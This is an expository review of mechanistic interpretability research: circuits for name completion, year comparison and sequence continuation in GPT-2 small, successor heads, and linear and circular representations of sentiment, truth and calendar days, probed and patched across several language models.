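The rule "cross out any repeated name" gives no answer if both names appear twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this case in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", just before "John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small still preferred "Mary" about 89% of the time. In a harder version, "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice.

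The table gives the average logit differences. The extended circuits are ones that Nainani and colleagues built for the new prompts.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On the new prompts, the original circuit performs better than the model it is meant to explain, even though it should fail according to the rule. Nainani and colleagues traced this to an effect they call *S2 Hacking*, where S2 is their label for the second occurrence of the subject.

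S2 Hacking arises because the researchers test the circuit by ablating every path outside it. The circuit's only path into the duplicate-token heads comes from the second "John", because no other such path was important on the original prompts. On the new prompts, "Mary" is also repeated, but the ablation removes the path from the second "Mary".

The duplicate-token heads therefore receive information about the repeated "John" but not the repeated "Mary". Duplicate-token head 3.0 responds about equally to both repeats in the full model, but favours "John" in the circuit. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction. S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention about evenly between the two repeats in the full model, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The name movers then avoid "John" and output "Mary".

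In effect, the ablation picks out the wrong answer for the circuit in advance. S2 Hacking explains why the circuit succeeds under test conditions, but the original explanation still fails for the full model, which receives both signals and has to choose between the repeats in some other way. The original prompts could not reveal that the rule was incomplete, because they never contained a second repeated name.

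The parts of the circuit generalised much better than the rule. Nainani and colleagues repeated the path patching on the new prompts and found the same important heads. Their extended circuits keep all 26 heads and all 110 original edges, and add 10 edges for each extra "Mary". These edges carry the signal that "Mary" is a repeat, so adding them lowers the circuit's performance and brings it closer to the full model. The overlap is complete partly because the researchers started from the original circuit and added to it. The extended circuits recover only about 77% of the model's logit difference.

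Researchers only partly understand how the model chooses between two repeated names. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model usually answers correctly. The model's logit difference also depended on name order, at 2.83 when "Mary" came first and 1.20 when "John" did. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name comes first, and Nainani and colleagues think it may help decide the outcome.

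### A circuit for each prompt

On the original task, Miller and colleagues found that the published circuit was consistently more faithful when the repeated name came first, as in "John and Mary … John", than when it came second. A circuit averaged over both orders could therefore combine two somewhat different mechanisms.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, tested this by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, asks why a head attends from one token to another. With Ω for the head's query-key matrix, the attention score from a current token d to an earlier token s splits into separate channels:

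x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s)

Each u_k is a direction that the head reads at the current token, v_k is the matching direction at the earlier token, and σ_k is the channel's strength. A *signal* is what one earlier component of the model writes along one of these directions. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the head no longer attends to the earlier token, and records the removed signals as the circuit's edges. It then repeats the process for the components that wrote them. The method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt.

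In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups by name order. The template's wording made no clear difference, but in Pythia-160M the circuits grouped mainly by wording.

Name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. When the answer is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack", four heads mark "Kelly" with a feature that Franco and colleagues describe as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the answer is the first name, as in the "Mary and John" prompt, that cue would pick out the wrong name, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repetition and sentence structure.

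This is compatible with the reuse that Nainani and colleagues found, but it shows that two circuits can contain the same heads and still identify the answer differently. The team found a similar pattern when it gave a multilingual model the task in four languages. The languages shared many components, but some of the signals between those components were specific to one language.

The grouping is stronger evidence than the descriptions of the signals. A language model wrote those descriptions, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that passed a statistical test against random text. ACC++ also doesn't trace what made the MLP blocks produce a signal, so it leaves the same gap as the original circuit.

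### How much of GPT-2 small this covers

The IOI circuit covers a tiny part of what GPT-2 small does. It explains most of the model's average preference for one name over another in sentences built from 15 templates with single-token names. It includes 18% of the model's attention heads, but describes only what they do on these prompts. Many of the name movers, for example, also help predict the next token in repeated random sequences, and researchers have since found that the model uses much of the circuit in a task about coloured objects.

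Head 10.7 is the only component in this circuit that researchers have tried to explain across all the text the model handles. But McDougall and colleagues still cannot say exactly when it will suppress a token or how strongly.

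## Greater-than and next-in-sequence tasks

Research on copy suppression showed that a head studied on one task can have a more general function. Research on numbers and ordered lists raises the question of whether the same is true of groups of components. Head 9.1 in GPT-2 small appears in circuits for comparing years, naming the next day and continuing a list of months. Showing that the head belongs to all these circuits is easier than showing that it does the same thing in each.

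### How GPT-2 small compares years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model reads "1732" as two tokens, "17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. With s for the last two digits of the start year and p(y) for the probability of end year y, their measure is

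probability difference = Σ p(y) for y > s − Σ p(y) for y ≤ s

It runs from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small scores 0.817 on average.

In the corrupted prompts, the start year ends in 01, so a component that normally promotes years after 1732 instead promotes years after 1701, many of which are wrong. Path patching with these prompts identified seven attention heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and the last four MLP blocks (8 to 11).

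At the final "17", the heads attend to "32" and write the start year into the residual stream. The researchers saw this with the *logit lens*, which converts a component's output directly into logits, skipping any later layers. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits of the years after 32. MLP 11 does this for roughly the next 50 years, while MLP 8 affects the logits mainly through later MLPs.

No single neuron can make the comparison. If neuron n has activation a_n(s) and output vector w_n, and u_y is the direction that sets the logit of year y, the neuron adds

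a_n(s) × (u_y · w_n)

to that logit. The start year affects only a_n(s), which scales the neuron's pattern over end years but cannot move a cutoff from 32 to 57. A sum of neurons with different patterns can. The ten most important of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons already produce a rough greater-than together, and larger groups produce a sharper one.

It is less clear how the neurons read the start year. The start years lie in numerical order in a two-dimensional projection of the residual stream. Removing those dimensions hardly changed performance, although the ordering looks useful for comparing years. Erasing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' outputs lowered the score only to 0.647.

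To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the corrupted prompts to everything outside it. The score was 0.727, which they report as 89.5% of the full model's. When they corrupted the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the score fell to −0.366, so the circuit is also necessary on these sentences.

### Prompts that trigger the comparison

The researchers then tried the circuit on other prompts.

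| Prompt | GPT-2 small predicts | Performance recovered by the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" | above 32 | 98.8% |
| "The price of that gem ranges from $ 1732 to $ 17" | above 32 | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1732, 17" | above 32 | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" | above 32 (wrong) | over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 732 BC to the year 7" | above 32 (wrong) | over 90% |
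| "1732 is smaller than 17" | 32 (wrong) | uses other parts |

The wrong answers are some of the best evidence that these prompts share a mechanism, because GPT-2 small produces them through the same heads and MLP blocks that give the right answer elsewhere. They also show that the model has no general ability to compare numbers. For the list of years, adding MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11 to the circuit raised recovery to 90.3%.

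In every prompt where the circuit works or misfires, the century appears twice, so an induction head at the second "17" would attend to the token after the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads in the name-completion circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found that GPT-2 Medium, the next larger model, has induction heads that attend to the start year in this way. But repetition alone does not trigger the comparison, because "1732 is smaller than 17" also repeats the century and does not trigger it.

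Other models can do the task with different parts. DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2, lacks layers 9 to 11, including head 9.1, but keeps 87.7% of the greater-than performance, according to *What Survives Distillation?* (2026). Xu used an attention pattern specific to this task to select five heads in each of three larger models. Removing them lowered accuracy by 69 percentage points in Pythia 1B, but by only 1 in OLMo 1B and 5 in OLMoE. In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most.

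### Successor heads

Gould, Ho and colleagues came across head 9.1 through a different task, with prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". They applied the logit lens to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and only head 9.1 ranked the correct day above the other six on all seven prompts. On the twelve equivalent prompts for months, it was the only head that made at most one mistake.

They then reduced the model to four parts: the first MLP block, head 9.1, head 10.3 (which copies the current day) and MLP 9 (which lowers the current day's logit). These parts solved every prompt when both heads' attention was fixed on the day. The same four parts solved the month prompts, except that they gave "Aug" for August. A still simpler setup built around head 9.1 answered 83 of 100 number prompts correctly, though the full model does badly on them. A head can therefore perform a computation that the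 model mostly fails to use.

In a follow-up, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, turned the finding into a test on the weights. For a token t, they compute the logits

U W_O W_V MLP₀(e(t))

where e(t) is the token's starting vector, MLP₀ the first MLP block, W_O W_V the head's output-value matrix, and U the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits. The result is what the head would contribute if it attended only to t. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. The test covers eight kinds of token, including numbers, days, months and letters, and a *successor head* is one that passes on more than half of the tokens.

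By this definition, successor heads exist in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, although GPT-2 Large has none. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scores eight times as high as the next best head, which suggests that the test identifies a specialised head. But the test does not show when a head attends to such tokens or whether the model depends on that head.

In Xu's ablations on sequences such as five consecutive days, the effect of removing candidate successor heads varied between models. Removing five candidates lowered OLMo 1B's accuracy by 81 points, but removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 57 on average. In OLMoE, removing the candidates had little effect. Xu chose them by attention pattern, so they may not be successor heads by the weight test.

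Gould and colleagues trained an SAE on the first MLP block's outputs in Pythia-1.4B to see how a single head can increment so many kinds of token. The features that mattered most for incrementing numbers tended to track the last digit. For example, one feature responded to 3, 13 and 23. A linear classifier trained to read the last digit of numerals also worked on 94 of 102 other tokens, such as number words and months. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth".

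Edits like this that raised the digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 but in only 53% for months. Editing the features did not steer days or letters at all. The head passes the test on both "Monday" and "3", but last-digit features explain only part of what it does.

Edits to a lower digit usually failed, because successor heads promote tokens that come too late in a sequence more than tokens that come too early. The same bias would be useful for greater-than. Hanna and colleagues describe head 9.1 as one of the heads that carry the start year, but it also stood out among the heads for its direct effect on the logits. Its weights may explain this, since the tokens it promotes most when given "78" are 79, 80 and 81. It probably does part of the comparison itself, and the single function of promoting later items in a sequence would explain its role in both tasks.

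Other uses of a successor head are harder to connect to incrementing. On ordinary text, incrementing accounts for about 38% of the loss reduction from head 12.0 in Pythia-1.4B. The head also helps form acronyms, such as "MR" after "the Medical Research Council Technology (". A circuit for acronyms could therefore share this head with a circuit for counting even though the two computations have nothing else in common.

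### Numerals, number words and months

In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) looked for whole circuits in GPT-2 small. They wrote prompts that spread a sequence of numerals, number words or months over several sentences, as in "Kyle born in February. Anthony born in March". For each type of sequence, they removed attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time, as long as the rest kept at least 80% of the model's logit difference.

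Heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1 were important in all three circuits. Head 4.4 links neighbouring members of a sequence only when they are in order. In a prompt with ordered months and shuffled numerals, it did not attend to the numerals. Head 7.11 passes information about the sequence to the last token, where head 9.1 attends to the latest member. Heads 7.11 and 6.1, which Hanna and colleagues had to add for the list of years, belong to all three circuits, which makes sense because a list of years is also a sequence.

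Lan and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives the logit difference as a share of the full model's.

| Circuit | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Name completion | −7% | −16% | −9% |

The sequence circuits share more with each other than with the name-completion circuit, but they are not interchangeable. The numerals circuit continues months better than the full model does, while the months circuit does poorly on numerals. The circuit for number words needs extra components, perhaps to turn a number into a word. After "six seven eight nine", the logit lens shows "10" after MLP 9 and "ten" only after MLP 11.

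Lan and colleagues credit mainly MLP 9 with producing the next member of the sequence. The logit lens usually shows the last member before MLP 9 and the next member after it. Removing MLP 9 from the full model also does more damage than removing head 9.1. However, the logit lens readings were taken after MLP 8 and after MLP 9, and head 9.1 acts between them, so these readings alone can't show which of the two components causes the change. The performance measure is the logit of the next member minus that of the last one, so a component that only suppresses the last member also raises it. Gould, Ho and colleagues gave MLP 9 this suppressing role, and the two accounts may describe the same effect.

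Findings on how head 9.1 handles months differ in a similar way. Lan and colleagues found that its output for "August" favours "eighth" and "ninth" rather than "September". Gould, Ho and colleagues compared only the twelve months with each other and found that the next month usually scored highest. Both results can be true, but the narrower comparison makes the head look much more like a general successor head.

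Llama-2-7B has counterparts to two of these heads. Head 5.25 links sequence members that are in order, and head 20.17 attends to the latest member and has a successor score of 33%, compared with an average of 0.5%. These similarities are better evidence of a shared function than the team's experiments with removing larger sets of heads. The team found three sets of 80 to 90 heads for sequences. Removing any one of these sets also ruined at least 92% of two-digit additions and subtractions, while removing 100 random heads ruined 20–33%. The sets clearly matter for arithmetic, but removing so many heads at once cannot show that any individual head does the same job in arithmetic as in sequence tasks.

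### Names and colours

Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks that look less alike. One was name completion, for which they found that GPT-2 Medium uses much the same circuit as GPT-2 small. In the other, the prompt gives a worked example, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

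Of the 32 heads that were important for either task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and end with mover heads that copy the answer. But instead of the three S-inhibition heads, which steer the movers away from what they should not copy, the colour circuit has three "content gatherer" heads, which attend to the object in the question and steer the movers towards its colour. When the researchers blocked the gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

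The S-inhibition heads are also active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and disrupting them improved the result slightly. An analysis that only checked which heads were active would have wrongly counted them as shared.

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the three S-inhibition heads and one negative mover head could still perform their original function by forcing them to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. However, the researchers used the correct answer to decide where the heads should attend, so the result does not measure what the model can do by itself. Directing the negative mover head to wrong answers was also bound to raise accuracy.

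More informatively, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the name-completion circuit predicts. Intervening on the S-inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. These results are much stronger evidence of a common function than the 78% overlap, because they show that later parts of the model use these heads' signal in the same way on both tasks.

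Overlap counts also depend on the model and on the cutoff for importance. In GPT-2 Medium, only 3 of the 18 parts in the greater-than circuit are also used in name completion, and all three are induction heads doing their usual matching. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on the name task are also in the top ten for the colour task. In GPT-2 XL, the two top-ten lists share no heads, but four heads on the name list still act as movers on the colour task, where other heads have stronger direct effects.

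## Directions for sentiment, truth and calendar days

The circuits for names and numbers show which heads and MLP blocks pass information to one another. To find out what that information is, researchers often look for directions in the residual stream. A few dozen examples are enough to find a direction that separates positive words from negative ones. It is much harder to show that the direction also works on other text and that the model uses it.

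### Finding a direction

Researchers usually start with labelled examples and record the model's activation on each one at a chosen layer and token. The simplest method, *difference of means*, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. A *linear probe*, usually a logistic regression, learns a vector w such that w·x is high when the activation x comes from a positive example and low when it comes from a negative one. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) ignores the labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most.

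In a made-up example with two-dimensional activations, a positive review adds (1, 0) and a negative one adds (−1, 0), while formal language adds (3, 3) and informal language adds (−3, −3).

| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | (4, 3) | (−2, −3) |
| Negative | (2, 3) | (−4, −3) |

The positive reviews average (1, 0) and the negative ones (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points exactly along the sentiment direction. But this direction sorts the reviews badly, because the informal positive review scores lower than the formal negative one. Logistic regression would give (1, −1), which cancels out formality, so both positive reviews score 1 and both negative ones −1. PCA would give a direction close to (1, 1), which mostly measures formality.

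The probe classifies sentiment better here but is less useful for changing it. Adding (2, 0) to the formal negative review gives (4, 3), the activation of the formal positive review. Adding (1, −1) also moves the probe's score from −1 to 1, but it gives (3, 2), which matches no review. Marks and Tegmark use this kind of interference in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) to explain how an accurate probe can miss the feature's direction.

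### Why a readable property may be unused

A probe's accuracy shows only that the activations contain information about a property. The model may have computed the property for some other purpose, or the direction may track something that merely correlates with it. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activation along that direction alone. If d is a direction of length 1 and y is the activation from another prompt, the two standard interventions are

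ablation: x′ = x − (d·x) d

patching: x′ = x + (d·y − d·x) d

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. The features that the probe weighted most and those that most affected the model's output overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating the shared features flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%.

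Probes can also miss information that the model uses. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that patching some middle-layer tokens changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from tokens that no longer affected the answer.

### Sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia

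For *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) wrote toy film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and looked for a direction that separates the positive reviews from the negative ones. Besides the three methods above, they used *k-means*, which sorts activations into two clusters without labels, and *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's prediction as much as possible.

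They compared the resulting directions in GPT-2 small, then used patching to test the methods in Pythia-1.4B on new toy film reviews and on phrases from real ones in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

| Method | Cosine similarity to difference of means, GPT-2 small | Toy predictions flipped, Pythia-1.4B | Real-review predictions flipped, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | 82% | 17% |
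| Logistic regression | 0.99 | 86% | 17% |
| PCA | 0.95 | 73% | 12% |
| k-means | 0.83 | 73% | 15% |
| DAS | 0.87 | 100% | 54% |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0% | 1% |

All five methods found much the same direction in GPT-2 small. In Pythia, the directions from all five flipped most of the toy predictions, but only the DAS direction flipped more than half of the predictions on real reviews. DAS has an advantage because it optimises the effect that the test measures, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. However, it was not trained on the real reviews, where overfitting to the toy ones would have weakened its results.

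The team ran the ablation test on Pythia-2.8B, using real reviews that the model classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 percentage points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

Removing the direction only at commas reduced performance by 18 points, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. Replacing the commas' entire activations with an average reduced it by 19 points, which suggests that nearly everything the commas contribute to this task lies along the sentiment direction. In what Tigges and colleagues call *summarisation*, the model collects the sentiment of a phrase at a neutral token, such as a punctuation mark or a name, and later parts of the model use it from there.

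They tested summarisation further with stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and the model has to predict how one of them feels about an invitation. They fixed the attention patterns so that the model could not attend elsewhere. Patching the phrases about parties without their commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, and patching only the commas lowered it by 37%. In versions with full stops, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases, rising to 1.15 times when the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase.

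These results show that the direction matters in several settings, but not that it is the model's only representation of sentiment. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction could be split into more specific features, and that they may have found only what those features have in common.

### Truth in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The statements covered subjects such as the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Patching showed that information held at the end of a statement, including at its full stop, affects whether the model classifies the statement as true. This resembles the summarisation of sentiment, although the largest model showed this pattern only for some kinds of statement.

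The truth direction became more general as the models got larger. In the 7-billion-parameter model, statements about numbers clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained "eighty". The 13-billion-parameter model separated true statements from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". The largest model separated them along the same direction for both comparisons.

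In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A surface cue is unlikely to explain transfer between such different subjects. But a probe might detect *likely* text instead of true text. A negated statement can be likely but false. For example, "France" is the country to which the model gives the highest probability after "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text scored below chance on some data sets of negated statements, so likelihood alone cannot account for the transfer.

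To test whether truth directions have a causal effect, Marks and Tegmark asked the models to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and added a truth direction to the activations of the false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. With directions learned from statements about cities, difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter model and logistic regression only 0.13, though the two probes were about equally accurate. In the largest model, the scores were almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.55.

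The difference-of-means direction for likely text scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-parameter model. Truth and likelihood are strongly correlated in the Spanish statements (r = 0.95), so this intervention does little to show which one the model uses.

### Where truth directions stop working

Later studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

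In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and worked well only from the middle layers on. Researchers who probed only an early layer would therefore conclude that the model has no general truth direction, while those who probed only a later layer might conclude that it has one.

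Probes also transferred less well to harder statements. A probe trained to check how many of two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the model's activations contained the information, but the first probe's direction did not capture it. Asking the model whether a statement was correct made the probes for simple facts almost orthogonal to those trained without the question.

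Low cosine similarity can exaggerate such differences. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that activations varied mainly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can disagree in the remaining dimensions and still classify statements alike. The researchers therefore weighted the similarity of probes a and b by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

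similarity = aᵀΣb / √((aᵀΣa)(bᵀΣb))

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between data sets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with the user or when the prompt asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the data sets together worked on every one, so a shared direction exists, although the narrower probes did not find it. Steering the model along a shared direction made its answers slightly worse, while steering along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them, so the model may not use the shared direction to answer.

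Directions can also fail when the wording changes. In five models fine-tuned on incorrect answers, a direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original kind of question but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrased questions, according to *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026).

A failure like this could mean only that the probe learned the wrong direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ruled this out in their own tests by training new probes on each altered version of the text. Even the new probes got worse as typos, unusual word order or translation made statements less predictable to the model. This held across ten models from four families. The larger LLaMA-2 models had truth directions that generalised better across subjects, but in these tests larger Llama models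 were no more robust to altered wording.

### Other languages and separately trained models

Some directions transfer well between languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) took a direction for negation from English and applied it in English and three other languages. Across the models tested, adding the direction flipped the polarity in 48–100% of cases, and removing it flipped the polarity in 77–99%.

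Results for grammar are less uniform. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes to recognise correct subject–verb agreement in 17 languages in one multilingual model, XGLM-1.7B. The probes transferred less well between languages with less similar syntax (r = −0.66). For four languages, though, the probe did no better than chance even on the language it was trained on, so its poor transfer to other languages can't show whether the representation is shared.

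The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so a direction from one model has no meaning in a separately trained model until their coordinates are matched. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched them for models that had each learned a single language, by fitting a rotation from an English model to each of five others. Patching in rotated English activations changed facts such as a country's capital with 66–85% success. Patching within a single model, which sets the upper limit, succeeded 76–98% of the time, and random vectors in one such test succeeded about half the time. These experiments moved whole activations, so they show that the models arrange facts similarly, but not that any particular direction recurs.

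### Days and months on circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar SAE directions in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In some groups, the days of the week or the months lay on a circle in calendar order, much as InceptionV1 arranges the angles of curves. A single direction cannot represent this cyclic order.

Any two unrelated features can be plotted together in two dimensions, so Engels and colleagues needed a criterion for when a feature is truly two-dimensional. They call a feature *reducible* if rotating and shifting it can split it into parts a and b that are either statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a) p(b), or never active together. On a circle, knowing a restricts the possible values of b, however the axes are turned. Real activations fit these definitions only approximately, so the researchers scored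 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features by how hard they were to split. The circles for days, months and 20th-century years all ranked in the top 28.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the activation at "Monday", they located a circle on which day k lies at

c(k) = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing Monday's point on the circle with another day's, and everything outside the circle's plane with an average, changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore carries most of the information about the starting day that later layers use. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12 right.

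Researchers disagree about whether the points between two days on the circle mean anything. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through the days in layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved the activation along the curve, the model's prediction went through the days in order. When they moved it in a straight line, the prediction jumped between days that are not neighbours. This suggests that the circle is a continuous scale.

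*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) moved activations along a similar curve in layer 2, and the output changed in steps instead, barely changing near each day and changing quickly in between. Little computation remains by layer 28, so a smooth change there may only reflect how activations turn into logits.

Engels and colleagues had suggested that the points between days might represent times of day, because the activation for "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues saw this effect too, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activation by similar amounts. When they moved the activation for the prompt "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" halfway to a neighbouring day, the predicted hour changed by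 less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size along a separate early–late direction made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

The evidence therefore favours seven separate states arranged in a circle. But days are discrete, so the same may not hold for something continuous, such as colour.

### What computes a direction and what reads it

A direction or a circle describes what the residual stream contains at one point in the model, but not which parts wrote that information or use it later.

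Tigges and colleagues traced a sentiment circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small. In a toy review that ends "Conclusion: This movie is", some heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the word "movie". Others read all three positions and write to the end of the prompt. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58% of predictions, while patching all directions flipped 97%, so the circuit also uses information outside the sentiment direction.

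How GPT-2 small handles negation is also still unclear. In "You never fail", the word "fail" starts out negative and becomes positive in later layers. Between 78% and 100% of 27 such examples changed sign, depending on the method used to find the direction. Tigges and colleagues suspect that MLP blocks are responsible.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why a model might learn a truth direction. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Knowing whether the text so far is true therefore helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a direction. Experiments on pretrained language models supported this pattern, but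 a toy model cannot show which parts of LLaMA-2 compute the direction.

The calendar circles have the most detailed explanation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not rotate August's point six steps around the circle, although the circular shape suggests that method.

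They showed this by patching the intermediate result at layer 18 into ordinary addition prompts. In more than 60% of cases, the model output the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never output a month. When they patched in the other direction, from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output February. At the final token, where the model does the calculation, a circle of months or days appears reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model has computed the sum.

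Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP block in layer 18, do most of the addition. Ablating them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the block left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, each responding to the sum with a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. In the group with period 2, one neuron fires for odd sums and the other for even ones. The calculation uses circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than the 7 days of a week or the 12 months of a year.

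This is compatible with the causal test by Engels and colleagues, because changing the starting day on the circle would change the number being added. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and did not work out how its later layers turn 14 into February.

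## Learned features in small language models and circuits built from them

Researchers have to choose a concept, such as sentiment or truth, before searching for a direction that represents it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it can find features that nobody thought to look for. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used an SAE on roughly the simplest language model that has an MLP block. Later work has linked such features into circuits.

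### A dictionary for a one-layer transformer

The model has one attention layer and one MLP block of 512 neurons. Only the conversion to logits follows the block, so a feature's effect on the output is almost linear, and its weights show which tokens it makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of the block's activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

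They had first tried to do without a dictionary by training models in which very few neurons fire at once, which rules out superposition. The neurons still mixed unrelated things, because doing so can lower the loss even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common contexts that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

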